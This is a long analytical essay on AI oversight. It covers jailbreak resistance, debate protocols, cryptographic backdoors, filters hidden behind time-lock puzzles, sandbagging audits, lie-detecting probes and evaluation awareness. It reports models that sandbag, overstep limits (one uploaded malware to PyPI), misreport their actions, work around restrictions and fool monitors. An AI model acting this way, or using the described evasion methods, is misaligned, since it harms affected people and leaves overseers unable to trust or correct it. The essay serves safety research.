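R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

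The guarantee holds because the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. The noisy copies of the altered photograph look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the classifier's answers cannot shift by much. This is true for every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has thought of.

The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to a single value, or a change of about 0.012 to each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, which is roughly 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Larger photographs have more values, so if every value changes, the same radius covers a smaller change to each.

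More noise gives a larger radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually don't, because the classifier is less accurate on noisier pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49% of the photographs. They had to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that a given certificate is wrong.

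The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the photograph, puts a sticker on the panda or makes any other change larger than R. It also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A lie detector could give the same wrong verdict on every slightly altered version of a lie.

The limits are worse for language, because a small change in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Developers could instead smooth a probe, since its inputs are numbers rather than words. But the model being checked produces those numbers, and no rule limits how much they can change when the model lies in a new way.

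### How long deployed safeguards hold out

Companies protect their AI products with several layers of defence, and these have become harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the older system and more than 7 hours from the newer one. They have still found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

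Davies (2025), who leads the team that carries out these attacks, attributes the improvement in *State of Jailbreaks* to companies' spending on safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. On one model, the team took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, which the company had worked hard to prevent, and about 10 minutes to get other harmful material. In a public competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone is a poor defence, and supports the view that the balance depends on what people choose to invest.

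Attackers have invested too. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports that an automated attack beat Anthropic's safeguards for about $330, using 660,000 queries, and OpenAI's for about $210, using 800,000. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system and fully succeeded only once. The low prices are a little misleading, because UK AISI spent months developing the attack.

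The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier figure of seven hours came from a biology test, so comparing the two doesn't show whether safeguards have stopped improving.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model in July. According to the security vendor Penligent, the same document reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

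That same month, FAR.AI reached an apparently opposite conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's software, which automatically combines known techniques. The software found one for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

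The two results are compatible. OpenAI may have fixed the worst problems before FAR.AI ran its tests. Also, UK AISI's experts could study the safeguards and invent something new, whereas FAR.AI's software recombined existing tricks. FAR.AI says its figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and that a skilled one would probably find many more jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues saw the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks.

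Adversarial training has also improved since their study. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps producing new prompt injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of hidden instructions the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The model also resisted jailbreaks from attackers kept out of training better than its predecessors did, which is some evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

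Later models can lose such gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found its next models, released in November, less resistant to jailbreaks, and compensated by changing how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Majumdar and Chavan's proof that a defender eventually fixes every flaw assumes that later changes do not undo old repairs, but in this case they partly did.

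### From outside attackers to deceptive models

Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually come from people outside the system, whereas in oversight the possible attacker is the model itself. In both cases the attacker has an interest in fooling a machine-learning system, but the two kinds of attacker differ in what they know, how often they can try and what they can change.

Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because secrets tend to leak. Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy protected MELON. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped, but not nearly enough. A deployed model may not know which detectors its developer uses, though it may have read published research about them. During training it doesn't need to know, because it can learn from the reward what gets past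 the detector, as some of the models trained against lie detectors did.

The number of attempts matters more. If GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of hidden instructions, a single attempt has about a 0.2% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. An overseer who shut a model down the first time a detector caught it would keep the model's chance of success close to 0.2%.

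Companies can limit outside attackers in the same way. UK AISI ran its automated attack from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and it says an ordinary customer who triggered so many alarms would probably lose access. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each one separately.

An overseer can limit how many attempts a deployed model gets at deception, provided that somebody acts on the alarms and treats one copy's failed attempt as evidence against every copy. If a thousand copies each get one attempt and nobody connects the failures, the model gets a thousand attempts. Training is worse for the overseer because the model makes a huge number of attempts and a caught lie only lowers its reward.

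A deceptive model also has more freedom than an attacker who alters photographs. Under Madry's rules, that attacker can make only faint changes, but the model can write any text, so a guarantee against small changes offers little protection. However, the model has to achieve its aim through what it writes. A faint pattern doesn't change the panda in a photograph, but a coding agent that sabotages a program has to put the sabotage somewhere in the code, where a reviewer may find it.

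Adversarial training is also harder to apply to deception because it requires correctly labelled examples. It works on spam because the added text doesn't turn spam into ordinary email, so the defender knows the right label for every attacked message. To train a lie detector this way, an overseer would need to identify lies that the detector had missed. Developers can get labelled examples by telling a model to lie, but Cooney and colleagues found that three of their four detectors did much worse on models that had learned in training to hide something. A detector trained only on instructed lies may generalise as poorly to real ones as Howe and colleagues' classifiers did to text added at the start of a message.

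## Whether checking can be made easier than deceiving

A lie detector has to recognise lies, including kinds nobody has labelled. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers another approach, in which a weak overseer can sometimes arrange a task so that a false claim almost certainly leads to an easily spotted contradiction, however capable the other side is.

### Random questions

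In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with little computing power that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict.

A prover might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y add up to 12 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 10. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum of f at y = 0 and y = 1. The honest answer is 4x + 3, which gives 3 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1. These add up to 10, so a prover defending 12 has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 5.

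The verifier then picks a random number from 1 to 100, say 10, and calculates f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 43. The prover's formula gives 25, which exposes the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 1, so the prover had a 1% chance of escaping detection.

Adding up the four numbers directly would have been quicker, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 values to add. The verifier can still remove the variables one at a time in the same way, and needs to calculate the original formula only once, at the end. If no variable appears to a higher power than 3 and the verifier picks each random number from a trillion options, the probability that it will accept a false total is at most 3 in 10 billion. A more intelligent prover would do no better, because it still couldn't predict the random numbers.

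Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof. (Polynomial growth, like n² or n³, is much slower than exponential growth, like 2^n.) But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the proof of this result does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when the two sides may consult a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, since nobody can write it out as a formula.

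### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each gains only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts 30 moves, with 10 options at each move. There are 10^30 possible games, too many to check, but the debaters can play one. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when a forced win exists, so a judge who knows the rules can answer the question by looking at the final position. With perfect debaters, a judge with only polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

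*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by going through it step by step, and the second disputes a single step that uses a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

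Cross-examination could extend debate to harder problems. A debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate and then ask it whether some statement is true, which makes a consistent lie harder to maintain. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this raises the theoretical limit on what debate can handle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, though measured gains from debate have so far been mixed.

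### Flaws that neither side can find

The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the right reply at every point, even if that takes an exponential amount of computation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. This work revealed what Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

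For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and the dishonest debater says it is prime. This debater splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but showing which one requires finding a divisor, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard.

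If an argument splits into ten claims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, it ends in 1,000 claims. If one of them is false, an honest debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't distrust every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would also rule out the true ones. The interactive proof avoided this problem because the false formula 2x + 5 was wrong for almost every value of x, so almost any random question would expose it.

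### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a program, this means explaining how and why every part works. This prevents debaters from hiding a flaw, but it gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that nobody had to spell out the whole argument.

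In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge directly, without needing the full argument.

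Suppose one of the prover's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. With the same estimates, an honest prover who knew that all ten claims were true would gain 0.1 every time. The prover can therefore gain on average only if it knows something the estimator doesn't, so a flaw that neither side can locate doesn't help it.

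Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average gain from lying close to zero. The proof guarantees that the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only when each round contains very few claims, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor exceeds a billion. Training might find a good estimator with much less work, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

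An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one that doesn't depend too heavily on any single claim. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so the conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as any one study. The conclusion of a mathematical proof with 100 essential steps can be up to 100 times as likely to be wrong as any one step. The judge may reject a correct but unstable argument, which makes the method less useful but no less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical claims and debate for the rest.

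Two other limits matter more for oversight. The guarantee applies to average rewards rather than to every answer, so it does not rule out a rare lie that does irreversible harm. It also assumes the final human judgement is correct, and the paper leaves systematic human error as an open problem. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Backdoors that no test will find

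Debate helps an overseer judge what a system claims. But a model, like the programs in the Backdoor Code game, may have a backdoor that activates only on a particular input, called the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval. If the bank can run the model but not inspect its internals, and if secure digital signatures exist, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model. Finding an input that reveals the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.

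For two simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. So white-box access does not guarantee detection, although the proof covers only models far simpler than today's language models.

The bank could protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers, or add noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing. Noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the triggering changes can be. The proofs are about a saboteur who deliberately uses cryptography to plant the backdoor, so they are no reason to think that ordinary training would hide one so well. They would matter more if developers let AI systems train their successors.

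### Filters weaker than the model

Kraus suggested having cheap, fast models read everything that a more capable system writes. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot always work, because for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them. A prompt can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

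A filter on a model's outputs can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, because the creator of a puzzle can know its answer without having to solve it. Letting a filter rewrite prompts instead of blocking them doesn't always help.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is true if "safe" means guaranteed safe for every possible model. A filter could still catch most deception by the models developers actually train, and the proofs give little indication of how often it would.

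### When defence is possible

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has studied which backdoors a defender *can* detect. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender sees a function and one input, and must say whether the input is the trigger. This is easier than the bank's task, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger before anyone uses it.

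With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. How well this works depends on how flexible the type of function is. VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which functions of that type can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time. But VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of them, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

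With realistic computing power, the defender can protect any type of function that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. Some types are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to do it at the end of a long series, which few inputs reach. The defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, fewer than one random input in a million takes more than 30 questions, so false alarms would be rare.

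An attacker can, however, scramble a general computer program so thoroughly that no efficient defender can tell whether an input is the trigger, provided certain cryptographic tools exist. The success of oversight therefore depends partly on whether trained neural networks are more like decision trees or scrambled programs. Training isn't designed to scramble a model, which is encouraging, but Christiano and colleagues could not settle the question even for a fairly simple class of circuits.

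They also assume that the trigger is random, which favours the defender, and they acknowledge that defence would fail without this assumption. A deceptive model might wait for something much less random, such as evidence that nobody is watching.

### What the proofs assume

Most of the results that favour the deceiver hold only if certain problems are hard to solve.

| Result | What must be hard |
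|---|---|
| Interactive proofs, debate and its two repairs | Nothing |
| Obfuscated argument about prime numbers | Factoring large numbers |
| Backdoor hidden from someone who can only run the model | Forging digital signatures |
| Backdoor hidden from someone who can read the weights | Lattice problems (about grids of points in many dimensions) or finding a group planted in a random network |
| Harmful prompts hidden from a faster filter | Solving time-lock puzzles early |
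| Harmful prompts hidden from any efficient filter, if the user and model share a secret key | Reversing one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to undo |
| Backdoors in general programs | Reversing one-way functions and telling apart scrambled programs that do the same thing |

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard 3-SAT is to solve. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input.

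None of the results in the table depends on this hypothesis. They assume that particular cryptographic problems have no fast solution, and the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial, though faster than exponential. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm doesn't speed up many related problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, in practice, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, more than any computer could store.

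The refutation could still lead to better attacks on cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written largely by ChatGPT, applies the method to some lattice problems. The attack depends on unproven conditions and is not practical.

A separate discovery bears more directly on the assumptions behind the backdoors. An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for two structured lattice problems, and in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that nobody can consider these problems hard for quantum computers any longer. The algorithm is too slow to use, and in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that three companion papers support the security of lattice encryption. The backdoor that survives inspection relies on a different lattice problem, so the discovery does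 not immediately undermine it.

A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would have much larger effects, because it would prove that P = NP. That would rule out one-way functions and remove the basis for all the hidden backdoors and prompts in the table. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises against expecting AI to settle whether P = NP soon. Such an algorithm would help the overseer by removing these proofs that deception can stay hidden, but it would also break much of the encryption that keeps a model's weights and logs secure.

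### Why undecidability settles little

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong. A similar argument rules out a perfect detector of deception.

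But an overseer doesn't need to be right about every possible program. A detector can return "not sure", and the overseer can refuse to run any program that gets this result. Many practical questions also cover only a limited period. Nobody can decide in general whether a program will ever send a forbidden message, but an overseer can find out whether it does so in its first hour by running it for an hour in a sealed environment with the same inputs it would receive in real use.

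Cohen's theorem applies to every detector, however intelligent, so it gives the more intelligent side no advantage. The cryptographic results are a more serious threat because they show that a saboteur could produce hard cases whenever it wanted, while Cohen's theorem shows only that hard cases exist. An overseer can still refuse systems it cannot check, or ask for designs that are easier to check, such as seL4, whose designers kept it small enough to prove correct. This means rejecting some harmless and useful systems, which a developer with competitors may be unwilling to do.

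## Whether access to a model and control of its tests decide the contest

An overseer who cannot prove anything about a model can still test it repeatedly and use white-box access to examine its internals. Researchers have tried both methods on models trained to hide something, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to rely on these methods in practice.

### Sixty tests and one blind spot

Suppose each test has a 5% chance of exposing a deceptive model. If the tests are independent, the model's chance of going undetected through 60 of them is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If every test has the same blind spot, they all succeed or fail together, and that chance stays at 95% however many tests the overseer runs.

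Real sets of tests fall somewhere in between. Anthropic used to give its models the opportunity to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes these tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Suppose there were 20 variants of each, and a model that got through one variant always got through the other 19. If it had a 95% chance of getting through each scenario, its chance of getting through all 60 tests would be 0.95^3, or 86%. Adding a fourth scenario would lower that to 81%, while adding more variants of the first three would not change it.

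The overseer usually doesn't know whether the tests share a blind spot. If there is a 10% chance that a deceptive model can recognise all of them, its overall chance of passing all 60 tests is about 14%. Running 600 tests only lowers that to 10%.

More tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are deceptive, and each test wrongly flags an honest model 1% of the time. The overseer runs 60 independent tests on every model and rejects any model that sets off enough alarms.

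| Alarms needed for rejection | Deceptive models rejected (of 10) | Honest models rejected (of 990) | Share of rejected models that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 448 | 1 in 48 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 120 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 22 | 1 in 5 |

An overseer who acts on a single alarm rejects almost half of the honest models. Waiting for three alarms makes a rejection much more reliable but lets about four of the ten deceivers through.

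Deception in everyday use may be much rarer than one case in 100. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises the Claude Mythos Preview system card as reporting clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. At that frequency, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would raise at least 5,000 false alarms for every real case.

### Audits of models with something to hide

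Researchers can measure how well testers do by training a model to hide something and asking people who don't know the secret to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran such an audit at Anthropic in 2025. They had trained their model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) reports that the team that saw only the model's outputs failed.

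This result appears to clearly favour access, but it comes from one model and four teams. The test also included no innocent models, so the teams could not have produced a false positive.

UK AISI ran a harder version, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then 80 more in which it could also train the models.

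| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before it had training access, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Yew was a copy, padded to look larger, of the small, trustworthy model the team had for comparison. The team expected more of Yew, so its real weakness looked deliberate. By the end, the team had classified two models correctly. The percentages probably overstate how sure people were, because the rules rewarded extreme confidence.

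The blue team exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer from a test, which made its scores jump. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. The method also raised one of Baobab's scores by 10 points, so a jump does not prove that a model was holding back.

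That is acceptable to a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model is. The developer can train the model this way and measure what it can do, without deciding whether the model was honest in the earlier test. FAR.AI's researchers point out that nobody knows of a similar shortcut for testing a model's goals, because those tests have no correct answer to train on.

The red team had directly trained its models to underperform. Models that sandbag without such training might be easier to catch if they reason about it in writing, or harder if they resist attempts to recover their abilities. Taylor and colleagues also decline to estimate error rates from one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

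*AuditBench* uses an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of scarce human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and only one had to be right.

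With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write a variety of texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It didn't examine the suspect model's internal activity. None of the tools that read or altered internal activity did as well. One of them, which was meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

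The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2% against the hardest. Tools that read internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on average they lowered the agent's success rate with the models trained most strongly against confessing. An overseer who had tested these tools only on easy models would have overestimated them.

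The agent is partly at fault. In one model that cheated on programming tests, an internal tool picked up activity related to competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable auditor could make better use of the same evidence.

So far, eliciting behaviour from a model has helped auditors more than examining its internals. White-box access mattered in UK AISI's game mainly because it let the blue team change the model's weights.

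### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations while the model processes honest and dishonest examples, then look for a pattern that separates the two. UK AISI's blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and gave it true or false statements to match.

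Suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (1, 2) for the honest examples and (3, 1) for the dishonest ones. The difference between the averages is (2, −1), so a simple probe multiplies the first number by 2 and subtracts the second. The honest average scores 0 and the dishonest average scores 5. The overseer might set the alarm at 2.5, so a new answer with an activation of (2.5, 1), which scores 4, would raise it. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

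FAR.AI's researchers argue that a model must keep track of the truth to lie about it consistently, so its activations should contain evidence of the lie even when its words do not. They also like probes because a probe has no goals and so cannot take sides. To illustrate the danger with other monitors, they trained a model that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own answers about biological weapons. Another of their models persuaded a weak monitor to accept a fake solution to a programming problem, even though the researchers had warned the monitor about that kind of cheating.

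However, a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. In UK AISI's game, the probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless wording habits in Baobab and didn't work on Oak. The blue team suspected Maple because it had compared Maple with too small a sample of ordinary conversation, and the effect vanished when Taylor and colleagues used a larger sample. Because so many results were confusing, the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and set aside its best evidence against Cedar.

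This also helps explain why the error rates that Hollinsworth, Cooney and their colleagues measured varied so much with the detector's training data and the kind of lie. An overseer can't tell from any of those figures what to expect from a model that has learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

Better figures would require more examples of real deception, which are hard to find. To label a statement a lie, a researcher has to know that the model believed something else. Instructed lies are easy to label, but both they and planted secrets can be unrepresentative of real deception. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small and readable part of a model, so their hidden behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop over a whole training run.

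A small collection of real lies doesn't support strong conclusions either. A detector that catches only 55% of lies has about a 5% chance of catching five out of five, so a detector with a perfect record on five known lies could still miss almost half of the rest. To be similarly confident that a detector catches at least 95%, an overseer would need it to catch about 60 known lies without a miss, and those lies would have to be typical of the ones that matter. FAR.AI's researchers want AI companies to share what they have learned from their own monitoring, since outsiders are building tests without knowing what the companies have already seen.

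### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is the most likely source of a blind spot shared by every test. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often said in all three that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of this when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results as a guide to its real behaviour.

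More capable models should be better at noticing tests. *AI Deception* lists a model's understanding of the world and of itself among the abilities it needs to deceive, and recognising an artificial situation draws on the same knowledge. But awareness doesn't always rise with capability. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and removing one dataset made the more capable Opus 4.5 much less aware of tests. Developers therefore have some control over how readily a model suspects a test, although they can't stop a very capable one from working it out.

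In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. They were attempting hacking exercises whose instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left them with internet access.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

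Anthropic investigated by replaying the incident from chosen moments and changing what the model saw. It showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

Stronger hints that the target was real also changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to uploading the software, the hints raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It gave up that route only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described a question as a private note that its operators would not read.

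No investigator could do this with a human suspect, and it led Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July, the company had said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It still found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, and its tools for reading internal activity gave only weak hints that the model's words differed from its internal state. Anthropic's researchers trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because they have the most experience with that evidence.

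When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the biased reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This comes close to deception in the functional sense, because the monitor formed a false belief that would have let the model carry on. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

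Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated copy of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. However, they did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The simulation can't show whether they would have behaved better on the real internet or repeated Mythos 5's mistake, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

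### A shelved model and a false tip

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

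OpenAI gave up a product launch because of these tests, which is good evidence that tests can affect what happens. The company did not need to establish what the model intended, because the model did worse than its predecessor and that was reason enough. But a model that misreports its actions during a test is not very good at deceiving. A better deceiver would have reported its actions accurately until nobody would check. OpenAI will also learn less about later models from the same tests if it trains those models to do well on them.

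On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and the actions much less serious than the hacking incidents.

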